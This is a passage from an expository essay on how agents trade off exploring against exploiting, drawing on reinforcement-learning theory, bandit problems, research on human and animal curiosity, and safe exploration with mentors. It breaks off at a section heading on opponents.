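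An agent that wanted only knowledge would open the unknown box even if the known one gave a reward of 0.99. It would not have to trade off exploring against exploiting. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau says that for this agent "exploration is exploitation". Leike makes the same point in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

Ring and Orseau's best argument for knowledge as a goal uses a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it sees them. They compare four agents that have learned to use the device. An agent that wants reward sets its reward signal to the maximum, and one with a fixed goal gives itself the observations that count as success. An agent that wants to predict correctly gives itself predictable observations. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the device,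 because it already knows what it would write. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge. He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal that can't be faked, though he wasn't certain.

A knowledge-seeking agent therefore has a reason to keep its observations accurate, whereas an agent that wants a reward signal may prefer false observations if they carry more reward. But this argument covers only observations that the agent forges itself. If someone else forges them, they can be new to the agent, and it may learn a good deal from them even though the world they describe doesn't exist.

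The 2011 agent also had the noise problem. Orseau admitted to Muehlhauser that it might stare at a detuned television forever, because it worked properly only in environments where the same action always has the same result. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced its goal with expected information gain. They proved that the new agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

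*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tested simplified versions of these agents in small simulated mazes, averaging the results over 50 runs. The agents that sought improbable observations were vulnerable to noise, and explored less of a maze containing a random reward dispenser than the agent that sought information gain. In one run, the information-seeking agent soon found the dispenser, ignored it and went on exploring, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

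Curiosity can make an agent careful. Orseau and colleagues proved that their knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps it can't escape from, since it would have little left to learn inside one. An agent that only aimed to predict well might enter such a trap on purpose if everything inside looked the same. But the knowledge-seeking agent would accept any loss, however large, that left it able to learn just as well.

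### Whether a separate goal removes the dilemma

Most agents want other things besides knowledge. Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, argue that even these agents need not face a hard trade-off between exploring and exploiting. In their view, the problem as usually posed is intractable because both serve the same goal, reward, and the agent can't know in advance which will bring more of it. They propose that agents explore purely out of curiosity, and that curiosity and reward are separate goals of equal importance.

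Their agent compares the value it expects from seeking reward with the value it expects from seeking information, and pursues whichever is larger. They measure the value of an observation by how much it changes the agent's memory. An observation that changes nothing has no value, and repeating the same observation eventually brings its value close to zero. The agent stops exploring something when its information value falls below a boredom threshold. Without the threshold, the agent could waste time on noise or trivia.

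In the version they simulated, the agent compares its last reward with its last information value minus the threshold. They tested it against seven other strategies on problems with up to 121 options. It matched the others or did slightly better on most problems. It did much better on one where the best option's payoffs got worse for the first 20 trials and then recovered, while the other strategies did little better than chance. This is a good argument for curiosity as a separate goal, because an agent that explores for reward can give up on an option whose early rewards are misleading, and an agent that explores to learn is less likely to do so.

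The dilemma remains, because the agent needs an exchange rate to compare information with reward. Suppose again that it is the last round, the known box gives a reward of 0.55, and the unknown box offers 0.279 bits. If the agent values one bit at one unit of reward, it opens the known box. It would do the same with a hundred rounds left, when looking in the unknown box first would be well worth it. If it values one bit at three units, the information is worth about 0.84 and it opens the unknown box, even in the last round. A good exchange rate has to depend on how much the agent can still do with what it learns, which is what makes the original problem hard.

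Peterson and Verstynen acknowledge that their approach is a sleight of hand, because it replaces a problem they think nobody can solve with a related one that can be solved. They also say they can't yet derive the right boredom threshold for a given environment. Their proof is about an agent that already has both goals, so it doesn't show that an agent with only one of them should adopt the other.

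They also accept an odd consequence of measuring information by changes in memory, which is that their agent always puts some positive value on learning, even from fictions and lies. They think this fits people, who read novels and believe conspiracy theories. Trust in the environment's honesty therefore matters less to this agent than to an improver. A false review is nearly useless to a diner choosing a restaurant, but it could still interest someone who just enjoys reading reviews.

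An agent can seek both reward and information without having curiosity as a separate goal. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) derives both behaviours from the single aim of bringing the future the agent expects as close as possible to the future it desires. So we can't tell how many goals an agent has just from seeing that it seeks both.

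### Curiosity and what the agent will need to know

Psychologists have disagreed about whether people are most curious about things that are new to them or things they half know. Dubey and Griffiths argue that each answer is right in a different kind of environment. They start from the agent's practical goal of being able to respond correctly to whatever comes up next.

Let p be the probability that the agent will need to respond to a particular thing, and let h be how many times it has met that thing before. They assume that the agent's chance of knowing the right response is 1 − e^(−h), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The value of the agent's knowledge is the sum of p(1 − e^(−h)) over everything it might meet. One more exposure to something raises this value at a rate of

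p × e^(−h),

which they identify with the agent's curiosity about it.

If everything is equally likely to come up, p does not depend on h, and curiosity is highest for whatever the agent has met least. If p instead rises in proportion to h, so that the agent is most likely to need the things it has met most often, curiosity is proportional to h × e^(−h). This peaks at h = 1, when the agent has about a 63% chance of knowing the right response.

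When you are learning names in a new job, the colleagues you have met most often are probably the ones you will meet again, so it makes sense to work on the names you half know. At a party where you might be introduced to anyone next, it makes more sense to start with the names you know least. The better choice depends on whether past encounters are a good guide to future ones, which depends partly on how stable you think your surroundings are.

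Dubey and Griffiths tested this with 40 trivia questions. They recruited 298 people online and analysed 220, after excluding those who looked up almost none or almost all of the answers. Participants first rated how confident they were about each question and how curious they were about its answer. They could then reveal any answers they liked, waiting ten seconds for each, before taking a short quiz that paid $0.08 per correct answer. For 118 people, the quiz was more likely to include questions they had felt confident about. For the other 102, the questions were chosen at random, and everyone knew which rule applied to them.

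People in the first group mostly revealed answers they were moderately confident about, while people in the second group revealed more answers the less confident they were. The model predicts this, but the quiz paid for correct answers, so an improver with no curiosity would have had good reason to do the same. The earlier ratings come closer to measuring curiosity as an end. In those ratings, both groups were most curious about questions they were moderately confident about.

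Even if the analysis is right, a curious person can still want knowledge for its own sake. Evolution could have given people this desire because knowledge was useful to their ancestors. Similarly, hunger evolved because animals need energy, but a hungry person can want dinner without thinking about energy.

Gruaz and colleagues tested how useful six intrinsic rewards are in different environments. They simulated agents in artificial mazes, most with 100 places, and gave each agent one of the rewards. Three were novelty, surprise and information gain. A fourth, empowerment, rewards an agent for being where it has many options with predictable results. The fifth rewards surprise together with varied behaviour, and the sixth rewards reaching places that are rarely visited or hard to get to.

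Across 135 kinds of maze, agents that sought information gain were generally the best at finding every place and at learning how the maze worked. Agents that sought novelty were the best at visiting all places equally often. Each reward also had its own weakness:

- Surprise-seekers ended up spending much of their time in rooms where their moves had random results.
- Novelty-seekers often missed side passages in mazes with many branches, because they didn't try every action.
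- Information-seekers did try every action, which was a disadvantage in mazes where many actions led back to the same room.
- Empowerment-seekers hardly explored, because they expected to have little control in places they didn't know.

The researchers then hid an ordinary reward in the maze. Information-seekers usually reached it fastest when it was there from the start, or when it appeared after 2,000 steps and its location was announced. When it appeared after 2,000 steps unannounced, novelty-seekers did. An information-seeker that has learned a maze has no particular reason to recheck it, so it tends to notice changes late. Seeking information is therefore more useful in a stable world, and seeking novelty is more useful in one that may change without warning. An agent that sought both did nearly as well as the best agent in almost every case. These agents had perfect memories and planned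 efficiently, so the ranking may not hold for people.

### What people do with knowledge they can't use

The simplest evidence that people want knowledge for itself would be a willingness to suffer or wait for information that can't help them. Gruaz and colleagues cite an experiment by Lau and colleagues (2020) in which adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick. The secret is close to useless to anyone who doesn't perform magic. Dubey and Griffiths cite an experiment by Kang and colleagues (2009) in which people were more willing to wait for the answers to trivia questions they were more curious about. Someone who explored only to improve later results would not wait for an answer they never expected to need. Some of these people may only have wanted to stop feeling uncertain, a motive closer to a dislike of unknown odds, but it would be strange to risk a shock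 over a magic trick for the sake of later benefits.

Poli and colleagues studied how people explore in an online game where correct guesses earned them nothing. They recruited 67 students and analysed data from 55. In the game, three cartoon characters hid behind a hedge. Students chose a character, guessed where it would come out, and could switch to another whenever they liked. One character's hiding places were very scattered, another's often shifted to a new part of the hedge, and the third was in between.

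Students tended to stay with a character while their predictions were improving. When learning progress was one standard deviation higher, they were about 12% less likely to switch. When they did switch, a one-standard-deviation advantage in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, and the same advantage in expected learning progress multiplied them by 1.27. Novelty affected their choices less as the game went on. Students liked the most scattered character least, which suggests that noise alone did not interest them.

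No later payoff explains these choices, so the experiment is good evidence for some kind of intrinsic reward, but weaker evidence that the students wanted knowledge. Guessing correctly was the obvious point of the game, and they may have enjoyed getting better at it.

Modirshanechi and colleagues tested whether people would keep exploring when it could no longer earn them more money. They recruited 63 people and analysed data from 57. Participants moved through a maze of pictures by clicking on one of three disks under each picture, and had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, paying 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. However, the maze always led to the same goal, and the researchers decided at random how much that goal paid each person. People whose goal paid 2 francs therefore had good reason to look for a better one, while those whose goal paid 4 francs could not earn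 more by searching.

One disk on the way to the goal led into a set of 50 pictures. Most of the disks in these pictures led to another of the 50 at random. This set was the experiment's version of the noisy television, except that participants could change the picture themselves by choosing a disk.

The less their goal paid, the longer people searched before returning to it, and the more of their time they spent among the random pictures. Both correlations were about −0.5. People with the 2-franc goal showed no sign of searching less as the experiment went on. Some of the 17 people with the 4-franc goal also kept exploring the random pictures, although they had no better goal to find. They were probably not just lost, since 30 of the 57 participants could draw the whole path to the goal afterwards.

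Much of this exploration is consistent with seeking improvement. People explored more when they could hope for more money, and the 2-franc group had no way of knowing that the better goals were practically out of reach. The 4-franc group's behaviour is harder to explain that way. The researchers excluded four people, three of them with the 4-franc goal, because they took more than three times as many steps as their group's average, which the researchers interpreted as inattention. If these people were exploring, the exclusion removed some of the most curious people in the experiment.

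The researchers then compared four models of the choices, and the one that sought novelty did best in all three groups. The model that sought information gain came second, ahead of one that sought surprise and one with no intrinsic reward. By the fifth trip to the goal, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of people's choices, compared with 33% for random guessing. The novelty model has about 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers describe it as a summary of behaviour that may not reflect how people decide.

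If people were seeking novelty, the result counts against the idea that they explored because they wanted knowledge. Someone who wanted to understand the maze would have lost interest after seeing that the 50 pictures led to one another at random, but someone bored with the path to the goal might have kept going back to see different pictures. The experiment is evidence of an intrinsic reward, but that reward may be closer to relief from boredom than to curiosity about anything in particular.

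### When information becomes useful

The Horizon task, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, varies the usefulness of information while keeping the options the same. Players choose between two slot machines whose average payoffs they don't know. According to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, each machine's payoffs vary around its average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the player's first four choices in each game are fixed. The player then has either one free choice or six.

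In some games, the fixed choices have the player try one machine once and the other three times. A player with six free choices can then try the less familiar machine and use what they learn in the remaining five, whereas a player with only one has no later choice in which to use it. Wilson and colleagues found that people chose the less familiar machine more often when they had more choices left. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* uses the size of this increase to measure directed exploration, which is exploration aimed at getting information.

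This is strong evidence that people explore to choose better later. If they wanted knowledge only for its own sake, they would have the same reason to try the less familiar machine whether they had one free choice or six.

But it is not evidence that people lack such a desire. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that subtracting people's behaviour in the one-choice games controls for how much each person likes or dislikes ambiguity. The subtraction also removes any curiosity that is the same in short and long games. The one-choice games are like the last round with the two boxes, where only an agent with some other motive would pay to look. But a player who dislikes unknown odds may avoid the less familiar machine in these games even if they are curious about it. The most curious person in the experiment might pick the less familiar machine in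 every game, short or long, and get a directed exploration score of zero.

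## Caution: dangers that cannot be undone

In the two-box game so far, the worst result of opening the unknown box was earning nothing for a round. Now suppose the box may also hold a trap. With probability q, opening it for the first time ruins the agent, which then earns nothing in that round or any later one. If the agent survives, the box is safe from then on and pays as before.

Exploring was worth 13/12 over two rounds without the trap. Now the agent gets that amount only if it survives, so exploring is worth (1 − q) × 13/12. Opening the known box twice is still worth 1. The agent should therefore explore only if q is below 1/13, or about 7.7%.

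A longer game raises this limit, but only up to a point.

| Rounds in the game | Highest risk of ruin worth taking |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 0.123 |
| No limit | 0.200 |

The last row is for an agent with an unlimited future that cares about late payoffs as much as early ones. If it survives, it can find out which box is better and average 0.625 per round in the long run, against 0.5 from the known box. Exploring is worthwhile if (1 − q) × 0.625 is more than 0.5, so q must be below 1/5. Above that, no future is long enough to justify the risk, because extra rounds increase both what the agent can gain from learning and what it would lose by dying.

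This agent turns down a 10% risk of ruin in the two-round game because the expected payoff is too low, not because it has a special dislike of danger. An agent that also feared ruin would turn down some smaller risks that this one accepts.

The danger would be much worse if it came with every opening. With a 1% risk each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 openings, and if it never stops opening the box, it is certain to be ruined eventually.

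### Why no agent can avoid every trap

Unlike the agent above, the one in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) doesn't know how likely the trap is. It has two actions and could be in either of two environments. In the first, one action always gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the actions swap roles. The agent can find out which environment it is in only by acting, and any rule it follows will do badly in at least one of them.

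*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem it calls "Heaven or Hell", in which an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it.

Most mathematical work on learning avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some of it assumes that the agent can always return to where it was, or that the environment restarts every so often. Other work judges the agent only on how well it does from its present position. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has landed in Hell is a success by that standard, because all its actions are now equally good.

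### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that meeting this forgiving standard in every environment is dangerous in itself. At each step, their agents choose an action, then receive an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It need not restart, let the agent undo its mistakes or keep the same rules over time.

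An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current situation, with probability 1. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent needs to do this only on average over time. The theorem also assumes that the agent's true environment satisfies a condition called No Heaven, which rules out any course of action that brings the agent ever closer to the maximum reward forever.

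One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying such things. Suppose it gave up on some course of action after a certain number of tries. Among the environments it has to do well in, there is one that would look the same as the real one unless the agent tried once more, which would bring it the maximum reward forever. The agent would give up there too, and would fall short of the best available reward every time it passed up the chance, so it would not be optimal in that environment.

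To preserve its guarantee, the agent must therefore keep trying every course of action that a computer program could specify, in every recognisable situation that keeps coming up. If one of these courses of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving n separate tries is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if opportunities to try that course of action stop arising.

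According to the theorem, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated. They chose that word because a person or an autopilot with no way left to destroy itself has lost much of its ordinary ability. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents.

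The result depends heavily on requiring the agent to do well in every environment. In the comments on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the paper, one reader objects that we know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so we don't need to explore so exhaustively. The post's author, who worked on the paper, replies that we are only pretty sure of this, and that even with more realistic doubts we must give up some knowledge or risk destroying ourselves. The reader is right about most everyday exploration. A diner, for example, can safely ignore the possibility that a fiftieth bad meal at the same restaurant will bring endless happiness. But an agent that ignores some possibilities can only use its prior to choose which ones.

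An agent that simply maximises expected reward will often stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never gives any reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that tries the second action at the start can expect an average reward of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 if it never tries. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and another try is no longer worth losing the certain 1/2. By giving up, the agent may miss a large reward, but where there are traps, giving up could save it.

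### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that never explores by itself. To learn, it hands control to a mentor and observes the mentor's actions and their results. The rest of the time, it takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

Mentee hands over control at random, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's behaviour. Its prior leaves it only a finite amount to learn, so its chance of deferring eventually falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues proved this, and also that Mentee's expected reward will eventually be at least as high as the mentor's. They do not claim that Mentee is safe, since it could still generalise badly from what it has seen and take a disastrous action while trying to collect reward.

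Mentee's test environments were simulated 10 × 10 grids containing walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee's average reward over 20 runs was higher than that of three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. It was also higher than the mentor's, although Mentee deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of steps.

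The researchers gave the mentor the hardest piece of knowledge, which is what to avoid, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could recognise danger by itself. But the mentor didn't know how to find rewards, so a mentor who knows only the dangers can apparently be enough.

Kosoy's agent relies on an advisor in a similar way. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent takes an action itself only if, on every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the advisor might have taken that action too. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act. Kosoy proved that, with finitely many hypotheses and situations, the agent's average loss approaches zero as its planning horizon grows.

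Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so Plaut and colleagues designed an agent that asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is too different from those it has already asked about. They proved that as the number of steps grows, the amount by which the agent performs worse than the mentor, on average per step, approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

However, they fall slowly. Ignoring constant factors, the bound allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps if one number can describe a situation, and more than 500,000 if ten are needed. The agent must also judge perfectly how similar two situations are, and nobody knows how to build a machine that can.

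Human children get this kind of help for years. Cohen and colleagues observe that parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that a child who explores them may break an arm but not a neck. By the time this protection ends, the child should know enough to tell which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

### A fear the agent never tests

An agent can also explore too little because it believes in traps that aren't there. Suppose the unknown box is safe, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that opening it means ruin. It will open the known box every time. It learns nothing about the unknown box from the reward of 0.5 it gets each time, so after a thousand rounds it will still think the chance of ruin is 50%.

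Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a prior can trap AIXI, the ideal reward-maximising agent, in almost any routine in this way. For any routine that a computer program could carry out, they give most of the prior to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. The rest goes to the ordinary mixture of possible environments. As long as the agent follows the routine, both predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights.

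They call this the dogmatic prior. In one version, the agent is about 99% sure that deviating leads to hell. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even if the remaining 1% brought the maximum reward, deviating would be worth no more than 0.01 on average. The agent therefore keeps to its routine unless it expects the routine to earn 0.01 or less.

Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly in a sequence of zeros and ones. With the wrong prior, it may stick to a routine that gets only a third of the digits right, even though random guessing would get half, because it expects lasting low rewards if it deviates. An agent that looks only one step ahead ignores that threat and learns the sequence. A longer horizon usually gives an agent more reason to explore, but here it discourages exploration.

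Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Their result also applies to other agents that update by conditioning, if one can choose the prior freely. So telling an agent to maximise expected reward doesn't determine how careful it will be.

Forcing the agent to explore would expose the false belief, but it would also make the agent test its correct beliefs about danger. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, an agent designed to explore enough, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

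### Finding out without falling in

*Musings on Exploration* argues that false fears like this should rarely last, because the agent can usually find the relevant evidence elsewhere. Small tests in uninhabited places, together with some modelling, are enough to show that launching a whole nuclear arsenal would be a disaster. If a very powerful particle accelerator might destroy the universe, the physics responsible would presumably leave traces at lower energies.

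The post also appeals to simplicity. A world where one particular action triggers a catastrophe, with no sign of it anywhere else, needs an extra law just for that action, so an agent that favours simpler hypotheses will give such a world a low probability. This is a good reply to most arbitrary fears, but even a low probability of losing everything may deter an agent, as 8% does in the two-round game.

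One of Kosoy's two objections in the comments is that some fairly simple hypotheses make good predictions up to a critical moment and then make harmful ones. At that moment, the agent faces an irreversible choice with no earlier evidence to guide it. Kosoy's answer is to have the agent hand control to its advisor at exactly that point.

The other objection is that what counts as a trap depends on how we divide our uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while B gives a 50% chance of each. If we treat this as one environment with uncertain results, A is the better gamble, and an agent that takes it has made no mistake even if it ends up in hell. But we could describe it as many environments, each with a fixed result for A. Then A is a trap in some of them, and no agent can be sure of avoiding hell. Both descriptions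 give the same overall probabilities, so an agent that maximises expected utility chooses A either way.

In one of Kosoy's more realistic examples, quantum events look random, but a deeper theory would predict them. A strategy that seems best to someone who knows only quantum theory might look suicidal to someone who knows the deeper theory. Kosoy concludes that we can't realistically build an agent that will almost certainly deal with every trap, but we can aim for one that acts optimally given our own beliefs.

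This seems right, and it suggests when the division into hypotheses matters in practice. Suppose opening an unknown box carries a 30% risk of ruin. If the outcome is pure chance, settled only when the agent opens the box, there is nothing to find out beforehand. If instead 30% of such boxes have a trap inside, the risk of opening one unchecked is the same, but a careful agent could check for the trap first.

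### Exploring for the sake of safety

Suppose the agent can look underneath the box and see for certain whether it has a trap. In the game with no limit on rounds, an agent facing a 30% risk would not open the box unchecked, so it would average 0.5. If it looks first, it finds a trap 30% of the time and keeps the known box, and the other 70% of the time it explores safely, for an average of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.625 = 0.5875. Looking is worthwhile even if it uses up a round, because one round doesn't change the long-run average.

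Caution therefore gives this agent a reason to explore, but a greater fear of traps does not always make that reason stronger. If the risk of a trap is 10%, looking adds 0.05 per round to the average. The gain rises to 0.1 at a risk of 20%, where the agent is undecided about opening the box, then falls to 0.05 at 60% and 0.0125 at 90%. An agent that is almost certain of a trap has little reason to look, because looking would rarely change its mind.

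The penguins that wait for another bird to dive first are also inspecting from a distance, at the other bird's risk.

An agent that can't inspect a danger may still be able to test it on a small scale. Plaut and colleagues mention that someone who survives severe food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) applies this idea to an agent that has no mentor. In each situation, the agent can do nothing, which gives a reward of 0, or follow a policy that works well in familiar situations. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on how negative it can be.

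The agent assumes that similar situations have similar payoffs, which limits the harm a mistake can do in a situation close to a familiar one. It divides these nearby situations into small groups and keeps acting in each group until the results show that acting there does harm. It never acts in situations beyond a certain distance from familiar ones. An agent with more time can recover from larger mistakes, so this distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps and is twice as large for a million steps as for a thousand. Liaw and Plaut proved that the agent's average loss compared with perfect choices falls to zero over time if its situations keep coming from the same distribution.

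Liaw and Plaut also proved that this kind of caution can be necessary but not sufficient. An agent that always acts on its first opportunity, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is far from familiar ground, no agent is guaranteed to learn what it needs. They acknowledge that an agent in their model can recover from any loss if it has enough steps left. Their agent can handle very large losses, but its guarantee does not cover traps like the one in the box.

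An agent can also prepare for danger by learning where to find shelter. *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice* reports that mice fled from a threatening sound every time they heard it outside a shelter, but only 6% of the time when they were already inside. The paper concludes that the mice were trying to reach safety and already knew where it was when they started running.

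They need some time to learn this. In *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process*, mice had 10 minutes in an open arena before the threats began, which was enough for them to find the shelter and make it their home base. When an obstacle blocked the way, they had 20 minutes so they could also learn the route around it. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* found that mice preferred shorter escape routes the first time they faced a threat, and that their choices did not change much with practice. They had probably learned the routes while exploring, but their preference for short ones seems to be innate.

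Exploration made these mice safer, but they may not have explored for that reason. A mouse looking for food, or merely curious, would have found the same shelter. But an agent that expected danger would have good reason to explore early, because it can't stop to compare routes once it has to run.

### Curiosity and competence under fatal danger

Knowing the exits gives an agent some control over what happens to it, and an agent could also want control for its own sake. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, simulated agents that sought knowledge, control or both in a small world with walls, slippery ice and fatal lava. The agents started in a corner room and had to pass between walls and lava to get out. They could then reach a larger area by a short route across the ice, where their moves had random results, or by a longer route that avoided it.

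The researchers measured curiosity by novelty or information gain, and competence by empowerment, the reward for having many predictable options. They gave each agent 10,000 steps and repeated each simulation five times.

The agent that sought information gain discovered the most, but it often slid into the lava and died because it kept trying to predict its movements on the ice. The agent that sought empowerment never died, because it stayed where it started. An agent that sought the sum of the two explored most of the world, learned to avoid places it couldn't control, and made more discoveries per death.

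The researchers then tried a more complex agent, Dreamer, which had to learn to represent its surroundings from images. Adding the two rewards together still helped, but less than before. They also trained Dreamer in one set of worlds and then gave it ordinary goals in new ones. Curiosity prepared it better for predictable worlds, and empowerment for worlds with randomness. Agents trained on a combination generally did at least as well as those trained on either reward alone.

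So wanting control can make a curious agent safer, at least when danger and unpredictability occur together, as they did on the ice beside the lava. It would help less with a fully predictable trap. The agents in these simulations also had less reason to avoid traps than Orseau and colleagues' ideal knowledge-seeking agent, because falling into the lava only ended an episode. They could then start again and use what they had learned about the lava.

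## Distrust of the world: options that change or are set against the agent

The risk of a trap gives an agent a reason to avoid an unknown option. But an agent can also doubt an option it has already tried, and that doubt is often a reason to explore. An old result is less reliable if the option may have changed since, and it may be useless if somebody is setting the payoffs to beat the agent.

### Checking an old result again

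Suppose option A pays 0.6 in every round, and option B paid 0.4 when the agent last tried it. An agent that is sure B hasn't changed will never go back to it. Now suppose that, with probability c, B's payoff has changed since then, and that the new payoff is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Either way, B's payoff stays fixed from now on.

If the agent tries B again, it can expect a reward of (1 − c) × 0.4 + c × 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.1c in that round, which is 0.2 − 0.1c less than A would give. But if B turns out to give more than 0.6, the agent can switch to B for good. A changed B has a 40% chance of giving more than 0.6, and when it does, it is 0.2 better than A on average. Trying B therefore adds an expected 0.4 × 0.2 × c = 0.08c to the reward in each later round.

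| Chance that B has changed | Cost of looking | Gain per later round | Later rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | never worth it |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.008 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.02 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 2 |

This agent explores only because it doubts its own record, not because it is curious. That doubt can justify looking at B even when B probably hasn't improved. If B had yielded 0.55 last time, a change would more likely have been for the worse, and the expected loss from looking would rise with c, from 0.05 to 0.10. But the expected gain in each later round would still be 0.08c, because the agent can keep B if it turns out better than A and otherwise go back to A. With c at 0.5, looking would be worth it with two later rounds but not with one.

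Doubts about A would have less effect on exploration, because the agent sees A's reward every time it chooses A. The diner who suspects that their usual restaurant is getting worse can find out by eating there. The agent can resolve doubts about B, however, only by giving up A for a round.

Time can create this kind of doubt. If B has a 10% chance of changing each round, the chance that it has changed at least once is 52% after seven rounds. So an agent that has just tried B should leave it alone for a while and then check again.

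Biologists have studied a similar problem in foraging animals. *Tracking a fluctuating environment* (Shettleworth, Krebs and colleagues, 1988) models an animal with two feeding sites, one with a stable, middling chance of food and one that switches at random between a high chance and a low one. The model predicts how often the animal should sample the second site. Pigeons that faced this problem got nearly as much food as possible, though the details of their sampling did not fit the model. *Interruptions to foraging and learning in a changing environment* (1999) adds that predators, bad weather and competitors can interrupt an animal while it gathers information, and that many factors determine whether it should try to track a changing site at all.

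### When nothing learned lasts

The agent in the first example doubted the past but was sure that whatever it found at B would last. Suppose instead that B has a chance c of changing before every round. The agent has not tried B for a long time, so B's payoff could be anything from 0 to 1, and trying it once means giving up an expected 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

If B pays more than 0.6, the agent should stay with it until it changes, which takes (1 − c)/c further rounds on average. The expected gain from looking is therefore 0.08 × (1 − c)/c. When B changes, the agent is in effect looking at a new B on the same terms, so this doesn't affect the break-even point. If c is 0.1, a good B lasts nine more rounds on average, and the expected gain of 0.72 is far more than the cost. If c is 0.5, it lasts only one more round on average, and the expected gain of 0.08 is less than the cost. Once c is above 4/9,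 the agent should never look, no matter how many rounds it has left.

An agent should explore most when options change often enough to make old results unreliable but slowly enough for new results to be useful.

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives a more extreme case. A player tosses one of two coins in each round and gets $1 for heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and each round there is a 99% chance that it is replaced with a new coin from the bag. One toss shows which kind of coin the second one is, but that coin will almost certainly be replaced by the next round. The best plan is to toss the first coin every time and earn an average of 99 cents a round.

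Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, does badly here. At least 49.5% of the time, it randomly draws the hypothesis that the second coin always lands heads, so it tosses that coin. Liu and colleagues show that this method earns at most 75 cents a round. Several variants designed for changing environments make the same mistake. They forget old results faster, which improves their estimates of what each option pays now, but they don't account for how long a new result will stay useful.

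Liu and colleagues call this the durability of information, and their method takes it into account. The agent imagines a sequence of future payoffs rather than the present state of the coins. It then works out what each coin should pay now, given that sequence, and picks the best one. The second coin's future results reveal almost nothing about the coin in play today, so its estimate stays near 50 cents and the agent chooses the first coin. If the second coin were never replaced, its future results would reveal exactly what it is, and the agent would try it about as often as under posterior sampling. The new method did better in every changing environment they simulated.

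A small difference in how fast the world changes can greatly affect how much an agent should explore. *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (Keller and Rady, 1999) studies a monopolist who sets prices without knowing the demand curve, which changes at random times. Depending on the rate of change and how much the monopolist discounts the future, the best policy is either to experiment heavily and track demand well, or to experiment moderately and track it poorly. As these vary, the best policy switches abruptly between the two. Under moderate experimentation, the monopolist eventually gets stuck using only some of the possible prices.

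### An opponent who knows the agent's rule

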